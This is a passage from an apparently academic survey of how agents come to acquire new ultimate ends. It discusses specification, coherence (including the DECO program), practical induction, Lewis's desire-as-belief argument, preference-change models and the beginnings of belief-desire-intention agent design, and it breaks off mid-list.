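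*Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) gives the example of Aramis, a transport system in which French government bodies and their main contractor invested about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would enter her destination and travel there without changes or stops. Commuters might well have wanted such a system, but this description left open what to build, so the designers had to finish deciding what they wanted before any supplier could bid to make a part.

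The fullest account of specification is in a book by Henry Richardson. In the chapter *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) defined specification as a relation between two ends or norms, and distinguished it from both means-end reasoning and deduction. To deduce what to do from a rule, we need a rule that covers every possible act of some kind, and our ends don't usually have that form. For example, wanting a good holiday doesn't commit the couple to taking every good holiday on offer.

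If an end leaves so much open, we might specify it arbitrarily. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson proposed that we choose the specification that best fits all our other ends. The couple also want to save money, spare his bad knee and see her mother in Wales, so a gentle week near Brecon fits better than the Alps. Richardson extended this method to ultimate ends, which he defined more narrowly than usual, as ends we value *solely* for their own sake.

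Some philosophers would say the accountant can't choose rationally between the river and the choir without a common measure, such as pleasure. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver describes Richardson's reply to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who demanded such a measure. Sidgwick assumed that our most general principles must also be the most authoritative, but some of our firmest convictions are about particular things. The accountant may be more certain that the kingfishers should keep their reeds than of any theory about how to live.

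A belief-desire theorist can accept most of this. Davidson required only that an agent believe her action has the property she wants, not that it would *cause* what she wants. The couple meet this requirement because they believe that a week near Brecon would be a good holiday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a related view from Candace Vogler, who counts a reason as "calculative" if it shows that something is a step towards the end of an action or a part of the larger whole. For example, chopping nuts is part of making a salad, and someone who goes on chopping after finishing the salad is irrational. An instrumentalist who adopts this broader view can treat specification as a kind of reasoning he already accepts.

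This reply works best when the whole that the parts belong to is already settled, as it is for a cook following a recipe. The couple had no such plan to check. If they could just as easily have settled on a beach holiday, then no fact about what they wanted made walking the right answer, and they partly decided what their end would be. Their belief that walking would be a good holiday then explains why they booked it, but not the decision that made the belief true.

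Specifying an end can produce a new end or only clarify the old one. Suppose the footpaths flood and the travel agent offers the couple an equally good week at the seaside. If they accept without regret, walking was just one way of having a good holiday. But if they have talked about the walk so much that they want it in particular, they have an end they didn't have before.

The accountant and the rowing club's secretary might both want the town to look after its river. The accountant decides that this means leaving the reeds for the kingfishers, and the secretary decides that it means cutting them back for the boats. They started with the same vague end and the same facts but reached opposite ends, so at least one of them did more than clarify the original end. A Humean will point out that their other desires explain the difference. On Richardson's account that is right, since each of them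 looked for the best fit with everything else they wanted, but neither reached the new end by finding a means to the old one.

Specification is less good at explaining how people come to want something quite different. Garver gives the example of someone who wants to be a doctor, but finds that the more she sees of medicine, the better law school looks. Being a lawyer isn't a way of being a doctor. We could still call her change specification by supposing she had a vaguer end, such as having a worthwhile profession, but if we can always do this, all the way up to "living well", then every change of ends will count as specification and the label will explain very little. Specification helps explain how "looking after the river" came to include reeds and kingfishers for the accountant, but not how someone who joined for the company came to care about a river at all.

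### Making one's desires coherent

Michael Smith described another route in "Internal Reasons" (1995), a paper that Petersson examined. We start with the desires we already have and ask whether a further, more general desire would justify and explain them. Smith thought that a set of desires is better justified if it is more coherent and unified. He argued that if we come to believe the general desire would improve the set in this way, that belief may itself cause us to have the desire. The new desire would be "underived", meaning that we wouldn't want its object merely as a means to other things, so we would have reasoned our way to an ultimate end.

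Smith gave no example, so Petersson supplied one. A doctor wants to preserve life and to relieve pain, but sometimes she can't do both. After reading the philosopher Peter Singer, she thinks of the more general aim of not frustrating people's preferences. She realises that this aim would explain why life and pain both matter and would guide her when her two original aims conflict, and realising this is enough to make her want to pursue it.

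Petersson thought this was consistent with Hume's view that a belief can't produce a desire by itself, despite the apparent conflict, because the doctor's belief moves her only through the desires she started with. Ingmar Persson had suggested that Smith could explain the step by assuming that rational people want to have rational desires. Petersson thought this would be ad hoc and would make Smith's claim trivial. Someone who believes that *p*, and that *p* implies *q*, will normally come to believe *q* without any special desire to be logical. Perhaps a rational person can acquire a desire in a similar way.

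The doctor thinks about sparing people frustration, and sees why she had always cared about suffering. As Petersson saw, she doesn't look at a possible desire "from the outside" and ask whether it would tidy up her mind. Coherence therefore doesn't give her only a state-given reason, which would be that having the new desire makes her desires more orderly. Her reasoning also shows what she saw in her new end, which was missing from Davidson's account of self-criticism.

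It is less clear that coherence shows the new end is good. When a law explains a scientist's observations, we count that as evidence for the law because we assume most of the observations are accurate. Similarly, a general desire that explains our other desires is well supported only if most of those desires are for things worth wanting. For example, the volunteer who hates the rowing club may also hate the canoeists and the ice-cream van. A desire that nobody enjoy themselves near water would explain all three hatreds without being a good end.

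Petersson described a real case from a medical ethics textbook in which a man pulled out one of his eyes and cut off a hand. His behaviour was otherwise normal, and these acts followed quite reasonably from his unusual religious beliefs. Petersson found no structural fault in the man's motivation that would explain why we refuse to respect his decision.

He had two other doubts about using coherence as a guide. One is that several coherent sets of desires may be available. The doctor could become just as consistent by ceasing to care about pain, perhaps through conditioning. If she seriously considers this, she will need something other than coherence to choose between the two sets. Smith hoped that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. He admitted that nobody had proved or disproved this, and he thought we should keep giving justifications and see where they lead.

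Petersson also doubted that people know their desires well enough to make them coherent. He thought our friends can often predict our choices better than we can. The accountant may believe she cares equally about the river and the choir, even though her children could predict which one she would give up.

### A program for choosing goals

Thagard and Millgram's *Inference to the best plan* (1997, first published in 1995) tried to make coherence exact enough to run on a computer. It opened with a joke about a decision theorist who couldn't decide whether to accept an offer from Harvard. When a philosopher asked why he didn't just calculate which choice had the greatest expected utility, the decision theorist told him to be serious. A companion paper, *Deliberative coherence* (1996), argued that the right plan is often the more coherent one. Thagard and Millgram thought that people making a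 decision choose goals as well as actions, and judge them all together.

Their theory has six principles:

1. Coherence is symmetrical. If taking the job coheres with prestige, prestige coheres with taking the job.
2. Actions that together help to achieve a goal cohere with that goal and with each other. The more actions the goal requires, the weaker these connections are, which favours simpler plans.
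3. Two things that nobody could do or achieve together are strongly incoherent, and two things that are merely difficult to combine are weakly incoherent.
4. Some goals are desirable for reasons that have nothing to do with coherence, such as biological need, indoctrination or comparison with other people.
5. These connections also depend on factual beliefs. Howard may think that Harvard would make him happier, and then notice that his friends at grander universities are no happier than the rest.
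6. People decide by assessing the overall coherence of a set of actions and goals.

The program, DECO, represents each goal or action as a unit in a network. Positive links join units that cohere, and negative links join those that conflict. The goals in principle 4, which Thagard and Millgram called *intrinsic*, also have a positive link to a unit that is always active. Activation spreads from this unit through the network until the activation levels settle, usually in fewer than a hundred rounds. The agent accepts the goals and actions whose units finish above zero and rejects those whose units finish below zero.

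In one run, Howard's intrinsic goals were scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness, and he took the job. When Thagard and Millgram added his own comfort and his family's comfort as intrinsic goals, he stayed where he was.

Intrinsic goals are roughly like observations in science: they have considerable standing of their own but can still be revised. An ascetic needs food as much as anyone else, but after he adopts spiritual goals, his desire for food may influence his actions less.

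We can work through a small example by hand using a later version of the idea, by Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt. *Coherence*, a chapter of an online textbook on computational cognitive science, presents this version, whose elements can be goals, actions, plans or other mental representations. We sort them into those we accept and those we reject. A positive link is satisfied if we accept both elements or reject both, and a negative link if we accept one and reject the other. The best sorting has the greatest total weight of satisfied links.

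Suppose Petersson's doctor has a patient who asks her to stop a painful treatment that may be prolonging his life. The four elements are preserving life, relieving pain, her possible new aim of not frustrating preferences, and the action of stopping the treatment. Preserving life and relieving pain are intrinsic goals, so each is linked to a special element that we always accept, but the new aim is not. The weights are invented. The table compares three of the sixteen possible sortings, and she keeps both of her original ends in all three.

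| Link | Weight | Reject the new aim and keep treating | Accept the new aim and keep treating | Accept the new aim and stop treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of preserving life | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Priority of relieving pain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stopping relieves pain | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stopping conflicts with preserving life | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| New aim coheres with preserving life | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
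| New aim coheres with relieving pain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New aim coheres with stopping | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12** | **14** | **15** |

Of the sixteen sortings, accepting everything scores highest, at 15. The doctor adopts the new aim and stops the treatment. If she had never thought of the new aim, only the first four links would exist, and continuing treatment would have beaten stopping by 10 to 9. So an aim with no priority of its own can become one of her goals and change what she does. But the result depends on the weights. If the conflict between stopping and preserving life had a weight of 5, she would still adopt the new aim but would keep treating.

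By the same arithmetic, she scores 13 if she stops caring about pain, rejects the new aim and keeps treating. This is better than keeping both original ends and rejecting the new aim. Rejecting both a goal and the action that would serve it satisfies the link between them so, uncomfortably, an agent can become more coherent by ceasing to want whatever is inconvenient.

Intrinsic goals are essential. If we remove their two priority links, swapping acceptance and rejection throughout any sorting leaves its score unchanged. For example, accepting all four elements scores 8, and so does rejecting them all. Coherence alone therefore can't determine whether the doctor should want all of these things or none of them. A Humean can fairly say that the doctor adopted the new aim because of its connections with ends she already had.

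Thagard and Millgram thought their theory departed from instrumentalism. They pointed out that although we usually look for actions that serve our goals, we also adopt goals because they suit our actions. Someone who likes running every day may decide to run a marathon. An academic torn between teaching and research might decide to write a book based on one of her courses, which would help with both. They considered even a circle of goals, like the surgeon Kate's, harmless.

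But because the links are symmetrical, the network doesn't record whether the agent wants one thing for the sake of another. The academic accepts the goal of writing a book, but DECO would represent her the same way whether she wanted the book for its own sake or only to advance her career. A programmer could make the book an ultimate end by linking it to the special unit, but the six principles don't specify when to do so. Thagard and Millgram also admitted that DECO does not explain how new goals get into the system, though it can show why it makes sense to keep a new goal once someone has thought of it.

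### Learning what to want

The accountant could specify her ends and make them coherent without any experience of the river. Elijah Millgram thought that people also discover what is worth wanting by trying things. He called this *practical induction* and wrote a book about it in 1997. He had already set out the main idea in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), using the story of an acquaintance called Michelle.

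Michelle looked after plants in other people's offices. One of her trees had lost nearly all its leaves, and she decided to save it because a new one would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. When the tree recovered, she was thrilled. She learned that she loved bringing living things back to health, and decided that her next job would involve more of it. Her efforts to keep costs down had led her to a new desire, for which she could give reasons.

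Millgram compared this with opening the fridge and seeing a carton of milk. I come to believe that there is milk in the fridge without inferring it from my other beliefs, though I might take it back if the carton turned out to be empty. Millgram argued that pleasure plays a similar part in reasoning about what to do. When Michelle enjoys reviving the tree, her pleasure is a judgement that reviving it is desirable, and she doesn't infer this from anything else she wants. She can then generalise from several such judgements, as we do from observations.

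Millgram used "pleasure" to mean the feeling that a task is going well and holds our attention, so that we don't have to force ourselves to do it. This isn't a particular sensation, and we may not notice it at the time. Displeasure can also take a while to recognise. Pat, another of his examples, was a dancer in New York who waited tables to support herself. She lost job after job and cried constantly, but it took her a long time to work out why she was miserable. She finally quit on the first day of a new job, before taking an order. As she told it, she gave up waitressing because she took her misery as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, not in order to stop feeling miserable.

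An instrumentalist will say that Michelle had always wanted pleasure and just found a new way to get it. Millgram replied that this is like saying the purpose of inquiry is to feel convinced. Inquiry usually does leave us convinced, but we want the truth. Someone who only wanted conviction could seek out people whose looks and manner always persuade him, but if he knew that was why he was listening, he would find it harder to believe them. In the same way, Michelle took her pleasure as a sign that looking after trees was worth doing. Millgram thought that if she had only wanted pleasure, she wouldn't have cared about the trees.

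Practical induction fits the accountant's history better than the other methods. In her third year she enjoys her Saturdays, but she could be enjoying the river, the company or the exercise. To find out, she could go to the river alone one weekend and clear the canal with the same friends on another. If she still enjoys the river and is bored by the canal, she has learned something about what she enjoys, and on Millgram's view she has some evidence that the river is worth caring about. She can get this evidence before she has the end, and it concerns the river itself, not just the benefits of caring about it.

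In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram gave an example from his own life. He went into philosophy expecting to establish results that others could build on, and found that other philosophers took them apart. But he also found it very rewarding to try to establish results and to dismantle other people's. He recommended testing parts of a large ambition before committing to all of it. He also argued that people need to learn in this way because our occupations change so quickly. A migrating bird can manage with an inborn urge to fly south every winter, but nobody is born with the goals of a chemist or a factory manager, so somebody has to find out what is worth pursuing in each new line of work.

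This shows that practical induction would be useful, but not that pleasure is a reliable guide. If I doubt what I saw in the fridge, I can pick up the carton or ask someone else to look. The accountant can compare one enjoyable morning with others and see whether she is disappointed later, but each of these checks is another feeling or judgement of the same kind. Millgram accepted that pleasure can mislead us, as it does the drug addict. The volunteer has enjoyed hating the rowing club every Saturday for five years. To discount his pleasure, we have to rely on other judgements about what is worth doing, and he may not share them.

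A belief-desire theorist might also say that pleasure already contains a desire. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* discusses theories that explain pleasure in terms of what we want. If one of these is right, Michelle could not have enjoyed reviving the tree unless she already had some desire. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that this reverses the correct explanation, because to desire something is to represent it as pleasant. The essay points out that we can enjoy finishing an onerous task without wanting it to continue or wanting another one like it.

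That is a good objection to defining pleasure as a desire for more of the same. But Millgram's description of Michelle's pleasure includes *wanting* to do what she was doing. The theorist can therefore say that she began to want this when she felt the pleasure, much as Davidson began to want a melon when he saw one, and that she only generalised the desire afterwards. Even so, the general desire to restore living things to health would be new, and she would have reached it by reasoning from experience rather than by finding a means to an older end.

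### Does this turn desires into beliefs?

If experience can support a desire and later show it to be mistaken, the desire begins to look like a belief about what is good. Millgram argued that someone who desires a thing is committed to its being desirable, just as someone who believes a claim is committed to its truth. We would struggle to understand a person who insisted that he wanted something but expected only disappointment and regret from it.

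The dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* reaches the radical conclusion that belief-desire psychology is an expression of instrumentalism, so the two must be accepted or rejected together. Petersson treated them as separate, and he seems to be right. When Michelle next prunes a dying fig tree, her belief that pruning will help and her desire to revive the tree explain what she does, however she acquired that desire.

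A desire that commits someone to a thing's desirability is still not the same as a belief. David Lewis used decision theory to argue against treating desires as beliefs about what is good, and everyday cases also show that what people want can differ from what they believe is good. Petersson gives an example from his own family. His thirteen-year-old daughter spent most of her allowance on CDs and read every review of popular music in the newspaper. Her twelve-year-old sister had other interests but agreed with her about which groups were best. Yet when the younger girl chose music for herself, she might play a group she ranked lower and hardly ever played the one she ranked higher. Petersson thought she believed that she would prefer the better group if she had listened to as much music as her sister. He didn't think she was being hypocritical or wished she had better taste.

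The accountant might be in the same position on a wet Saturday in her third year. She could have good evidence that the river is worth caring about, from her own best mornings there and from watching the regulars, and still want only to go home. On Smith's view, she is irrational if her belief that the river is worth caring about gives her no desire to stay, while on Petersson's view she may just not have spent enough time there.

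## Can decision theory represent a change of ultimate ends?

Decision theory assigns numbers to beliefs and desires, so it can show exactly how an agent's desires change when she learns something, and what else would have to change if she acquired a new ultimate end. Davidson drew on Frank Ramsey's and Richard Jeffrey's versions when he tried to explain speech and action in a single theory. Jeffrey's version, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), stays close to the belief-desire model, and its beliefs and desires both have propositions as their objects.

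### What learning changes

A possible world is a complete way things might be, and a proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. An agent gives each world a probability and a value. The desirability of a proposition A is the average value of the worlds where A is true, weighted by how likely each one is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A)

Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change* that people often read this number as news value, or how welcome it would be to hear that A is true.

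Suppose that before her first Saturday, the accountant gives joining a friendly group a value of 10, joining an unfriendly one −2, and staying at home 5. If she thinks the regulars are equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, joining has a desirability of 4, so she stays at home. Then a neighbour speaks well of them, and she raises the probability that they are friendly to 0.75. Joining now has a desirability of 7, so she goes. Her preference has reversed, but the three values are the same.

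Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that on the standard picture an agent's desire for a single world doesn't depend on her beliefs, because a world leaves nothing open to average over. So we should look for ultimate ends in the values of worlds, though we can't identify them from one world's value, because it covers everything in that world. To find out whether the accountant wants the river clean for its own sake, we could compare the values she gives two worlds that are as similar as possible except that the river is clean in one and dirty in the other. She values them equally in her first year but not in her fifth. Jeffrey's formula doesn't describe how she gets from the first set of values to the second.

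Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference *fundamental* if none of the agent's other preferences, together with her beliefs, grounds or justifies it. Information can change a fundamental preference without being a reason for the change. In their example, someone who loves parties gets a letter about the death of a loved one and stops caring for parties, even though he hasn't learned that they are duller than he thought.

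### Lewis against desire as belief

If wanting something were the same as believing it good, evidence about what is good could give the accountant a new end. David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) that decision theory rules out this equivalence, and he gave a shorter argument in a 1996 sequel. Hájek and Pettit set out the shorter argument in "Desire Beyond Belief" (2004), then looked for a way to avoid its conclusion.

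Lewis's target is the thesis that for every proposition A there is another, which we can read as "A is good", such that a rational agent's desire for A always equals her probability that A is good. (This requires a scale on which desirability runs from 0 to 1.) The argument goes like this:

1. V(A) = P(A is good), both before and after the agent learns something.
2. Learning A does not change V(A), because it only rules out worlds where A is false, and those worlds never counted towards V(A).
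3. Once she has learned A, her probability that A is good is what used to be P(A is good | A).
4. So P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" are independent.
5. But an agent can learn something that destroys this independence, and then the thesis fails.

Suppose there was an old weir upstream, and the accountant doesn't know whether the council has removed it or whether its removal would be good. She gives each proposition a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent. Then the oldest of the regulars, whom she trusts completely, says, "If it's still standing, it would be good to have it gone." Taken literally, this means that either the weir is gone or its removal would be good, so it rules out one of the four possibilities.

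| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The weir is gone, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The weir is gone, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The weir is standing, and its removal would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The weir is standing, and its removal would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her probability that removal is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but among the possibilities where the weir is gone, it is still 1/2. Her desire for the weir to be gone also stays at 1/2, since the old man has not ruled out any of the worlds where it is gone or changed their relative probabilities. She is now more confident that removing the weir would be good but doesn't want it removed any more than before, which is impossible if the thesis is true.

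Saying that desire only roughly matches belief, or is proportional to it, doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit note that learning can make the two differ greatly, in either direction.

Step 2 assumes that the values of worlds stay fixed when the agent learns something. Lewis defended this by arguing that a world already includes the facts about what is good in it, so we can value the world by those facts without consulting our own opinions about goodness.

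### Replies to Lewis

Some critics think this assumption is false. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's argument depends on an assumption that his own principles refute. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that step 2 is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using. The idea of news value suggests why. Something we are already certain of is no news, so its desirability is zero. Learning A must therefore bring V(A) to zero if it wasn't zero already. But this doesn't rescue the simple thesis, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* also refutes every version with only two levels of goodness, including the one in the weir example.

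*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) offers a replacement that is consistent with decision theory. A rational person desires a thing to the extent of its *expected* goodness, which depends on both how good it might be and how likely it is to be good. Broome thought Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. That makes it less useful for deciding whether a belief can give someone a new end, because the two sides can agree that desire matches expected goodness and still disagree about which explains the other.

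Hájek and Pettit kept the original equation but let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. Suppose "A is good" means "I approve of A", a view G. E. Moore discussed as subjectivism. When the accountant's attitudes change, the sentence expresses a different proposition, so Lewis can't hold the original proposition fixed and show that its probability stops matching her desire. Lewis had anticipated this move and thought it too easy. Hájek and Pettit replied that it works even if it is easy.

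On this view, the accountant and the rowing club's secretary don't strictly contradict each other about the reeds, because each is reporting an attitude. Hájek and Pettit suggest that they can still have something to argue about, because if they assume that their minds work alike, a difference in what they approve of is a sign that at least one of them has gone wrong. But the view also has trouble explaining how someone adopts a new end. If "it is good that the river is clean" only means that the accountant approves of its being clean, then in believing it she believes only that she already has the end, and that can't be her reason for adopting it.

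Hájek and Pettit also apply the idea to "right". On one version, the right option is the one that produces the most goodness as far as the agent can tell, so what is right for her depends on her beliefs. This use of the idea is more plausible, since people judge actions partly by what the agent could have known. But these beliefs are about what her options would lead to, so they help her choose means to things that are already good.

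In Bradley and List's model, each world combines a non-evaluative state, such as all the physical facts, with an evaluative state, which determines what is good. If the agent treats the two as independent, learning a non-evaluative fact can't disturb the match between her desires and her beliefs about goodness. The old man's remark about the weir does disturb it, but it mixes evaluative and non-evaluative facts.

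When the two kinds of fact are correlated, Bradley and List think we should give up step 2. In their example, athletes are judged by a decathlon. If we are good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, we would prefer worlds where the standard of athleticism favours jumpers. If we then learn that we will do well in the 100 metres, we might prefer a standard that favours sprinters. Learning this has changed how we value whole worlds, and nothing seems wrong with that.

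Their model does allow someone to reason her way to a new ultimate end. If the accountant found out that clean rivers are good in themselves, she would come to want a clean river even in worlds where it brought her no company. But the model doesn't include an account of what would count as evidence for this, so we would have to add something like Millgram's account of learning from experience. It also assumes that the agent always wants things to the degree that she believes them good. Humeans and their opponents have long disagreed about whether this link between belief and desire amounts to an earlier desire from which the new end is derived, and writing it as an equation doesn't settle the dispute.

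### Jeffrey's smoker

Jeffrey also found a way to represent people like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974), he discussed a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference. Jeffrey treated "he prefers smoking" as a proposition like any other, so the smoker can have preferences about whether it is true.

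We can check that such a person is consistent by inventing some numbers.

| World | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 4 | 0.80 |
| He prefers smoking, and abstains | 1 | 0.15 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 8 | 0.04 |
| He prefers abstaining, and smokes | 0 | 0.01 |

By Jeffrey's formula, smoking has a desirability of about 4.0 and abstaining about 2.5, so the smoker prefers to smoke. But preferring to smoke has a desirability of 3.5, while preferring to abstain has 6.4, so he would be glad to hear that he had stopped liking cigarettes.

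He can't learn from the formula how to stop liking them. Unless he can rewrite his own values directly, as some programs might, he has to do something like go to a clinic. The theory can rank the clinic against other options by how likely it is to change his preference and by what else it would involve. The accountant chose her walks along the river in this way. As with her walks, the ranking doesn't explain what he will see in abstaining if the treatment works.

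Suppose it does work, and he becomes confident that he now prefers abstaining. If he swaps the probabilities in the first and third rows, and those in the second and fourth, abstaining rises to about 7.9 and smoking falls to about 0.8. The values in the table haven't changed, so he seems to have acquired a new preference just by learning something. But he learned that his preference had already changed, so learning this can't have changed it.

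Other theorists let the values themselves change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a rule by the philosopher Richard Bradley for working out what an agent's other attitudes should be when her attitudes to some propositions change. Suppose the gap between the accountant's desire for a clean river and her desire for a dirty one grows by 4, and she believes that writing to the council would raise the chance of a clean river from 0.2 to 0.5. Her desire to write rather than not write should then grow by 4 × 0.3, or 1.2. The rule explains how a new end changes her desire for the means to it, but it takes the new end as an input, so it can't explain why she acquired that end.

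### Preferences built from properties

Standard theory takes an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes as given. *A model of non-informational preference change* makes the related criticism that the theory treats every other change of preference as a result of learning. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) tried to explain the preferences that standard theory takes as given. They proposed that people form preferences by attending to certain properties of the options. Someone who has suffered from gallstones, for example, may start choosing food for its healthiness and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

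In Dietrich and List's model, an agent's *motivational state* is the set of properties that matter to her at the time, which they call motivationally salient properties. Her *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties. To compare two options, we list each option's salient properties and see which list ranks higher.

In their main example, someone is choosing between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Her weighing relation ranks being both sweet and healthy first, then being only healthy, then being only sweet, then being neither. If only sweetness is salient, she prefers any sweet cake to any cake that isn't sweet, and doesn't care which sweet cake she gets. If both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one.

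Dietrich and List showed that this follows from two conditions, provided that the agent's possible motivational states fit together in a certain way. First, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, her preference between two options stays the same when a property that neither option has becomes salient.

The accountant's options on a Saturday may involve company, the river, both or neither. Suppose her weighing relation ranks both first, then the river alone, then company alone, then neither. In her first year only company is salient, and by her fifth year the river is salient too.

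| Saturday | Rank in her first year | Rank in her fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the river with the group | Joint first | First |
| Walking by the river alone | Joint third | Second |
| Lunch in town with the group | Joint first | Third |
| Staying at home alone | Joint third | Fourth |

This captures much of what happened to her. Dietrich and List call the salient properties her motivating reasons, and in the fifth year one of these is a property of the river, so the model can represent what she sees in her new end. It also allows that she could have come to care by noticing things. Dietrich and List suggest that a property might become salient through attention, understanding, emotion or simple awareness, but they leave the choice between these explanations to psychology.

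But the weighing relation is the same in both years. According to the model, the accountant already ranked the river above company when she joined the group to make friends, and only had to start attending to the river. Dietrich and List are willing to read this ranking as just a disposition to have certain preferences once certain properties are salient. On that reading the ranking is harmless, but we learn little more from it than that she would come to care about the river if it began to matter to her. They also allow a richer reading, on which the ranking records her judgements about which properties are better. That would give her a reason for the new preference, but we would then want to know how she reached those judgements. On this point Dietrich and List say only that an agent takes on a weighing relation "in the first place".

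Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that the model doesn't describe fundamental change, because the preferences that change are derived from the weighing relation, which is itself a kind of preference. They also object to keeping the weighing relation fixed. If a student called Paris has a weighing relation that puts any course with a lot of mathematics below a course with no salient properties, she can never come to prefer physics to medicine because of its mathematics, however her attention shifts. But people do sometimes come to love a subject they used to dread, and this violates no principle of rationality.

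### Did her tastes ever change?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker would have accepted a fixed ranking. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), they argued that fundamental tastes don't change, or even differ between people. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Stigler and Becker's strategy as finding something more basic that people wanted all along. On this account, people who stopped wearing shoulder pads after the 1980s always wanted social distinction, and shoulder pads no longer provided it. Heroin addicts always wanted euphoria, but taking heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later. They still want almost as much of it, so they take more heroin.

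We could treat the accountant in the same way, and say that her skills have changed but her tastes haven't. Perhaps she always wanted to be absorbed in something. In her first year she didn't know enough about rivers to find one absorbing, so she talked to people instead. After five years of learning about larvae and kingfishers, she can get far more out of a morning by the water.

This is a serious explanation, and probably true of some hobbies. We can test it the same way we could test whether she only wanted pleasure, by offering her something else that absorbs her as much. If she won't give up the river for it, Stigler and Becker could attribute a more specific taste to her, say for the health of rivers she knows well. But then they would have to say that she had this taste before she knew any rivers, and that everyone else has it too.

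Strohmaier and Messerli grant that a clever enough theorist can often find a model with stable tastes that fits the behaviour, but they doubt that it will always be the better model. If preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin, which acts on the brain, left all the fundamental ones unchanged, and the same is true of growing up. Stigler and Becker claimed that assuming stable tastes keeps explanations simple, but adding hidden goods like euphoria, and special assumptions about the demand for them, can make a theory more complicated than one that lets tastes change.

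Dietrich and List add that if learning explained every change of preference, an agent would already have to have considered everything she later came to want and given it some probability. The accountant, for example, would have needed an opinion about the appeal of mayfly larvae on her first Saturday. Learning alone also could not explain the behavior of an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he expects to want wine once he is inside. He already knows about the wine, but he expects its tempting properties to become salient and change what he prefers.

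Strohmaier and Messerli propose their own account of when fundamental preferences change. In their example, Paris now has a fellow student, Doyle, who prefers medicine to physics by the same amount as she does. Both see a patient die, which teaches neither of them anything new about medicine. Doyle switches to physics, but Paris stays in medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Paris was more *committed* to her preference, meaning that it would have taken a more intense experience to change it.

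On this account, an agent can change her ultimate ends without deriving the new ones from a deeper ranking. It might explain why the dead fish led the accountant to care about the river, while another volunteer, just as upset, went back to spending his Saturdays at the cricket. But intensity is only how strongly an experience affects someone. If she had slipped off the bank and nearly drowned, the experience would have been at least as intense, but she would have learned nothing from it about why a river is worth caring for.

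## Where do the goals of a belief-desire-intention agent come from?

We can read a program's code to find where its goals come from, but we can't look inside the accountant to find where her love of the river began. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are useful programs to examine because their designers started from beliefs and desires, added intentions, and usually gave each its own data structure. "Belief" and "desire" are the engineers' names for these structures. A program can contain them without believing or wanting anything in the ordinary sense, and Davidson thought this was true of most such programs.

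### Why add intentions?

On Thursday the accountant has to choose which stretch of river to clear on Saturday, the one below the bridge or the one above the weir. She likes them equally and thinks they need clearing equally badly. She picks the one above the weir, borrows longer waders, and tells the oldest regular where to meet her. Bratman pointed out in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people often settle their plans in advance, and that this occasionally means picking one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. He concluded that an intention is a distinctive state of mind, not a cluster of desires and beliefs.

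Bratman (1987) developed this into a planning theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) summarises its three main claims. Intentions control conduct, whereas an ordinary desire only potentially influences it. Intentions also have inertia, so we don't reopen them without some cause. Finally, they feed into further reasoning by giving us problems to solve and ruling out conflicting options. For example, someone who has decided to drive to a lecture in Amsterdam has no reason to look up the trains.

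Bratman thought we need plans because we have little time to think when the moment for action comes, and because we have to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves. We can leave most of a plan's details open. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, someone who wants to see Paris forms an intention in the autumn to go next spring, and only later chooses a weekend, a train and a hotel. He drops the intention when he has been to Paris, believes he can't go, or has given up a further intention that the trip was meant to serve.

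Some Humeans deny that we need this third attitude. Sinhababu argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that desires and beliefs can account for Bratman's three facts. A Humean might say that once the accountant has arranged to meet the old man at the weir, she wants to go there because she doesn't want to leave him standing in the rain. That explains why she sticks to her plan on Friday, but not why she named the weir when she rang him. Both sides start from things the agent already wants. Bratman's traveller intends to go to Paris because he wants to see it, and the theory isn't meant to explain why he wants to.

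### A design for agents with little time

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. They worried that if an agent works out the best action from scratch at every moment, the world may change before the agent finishes.

Their design stores beliefs, desires, a library of plans the agent knows how to carry out, and the plans it has actually adopted. Four processes work on these stores:

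- A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the adopted plans.
- An opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent's surroundings change.
- A filter removes options that conflict with the adopted plans, unless an "override" lets one through because it looks important enough.
- A deliberation process weighs the options that remain and produces new intentions.

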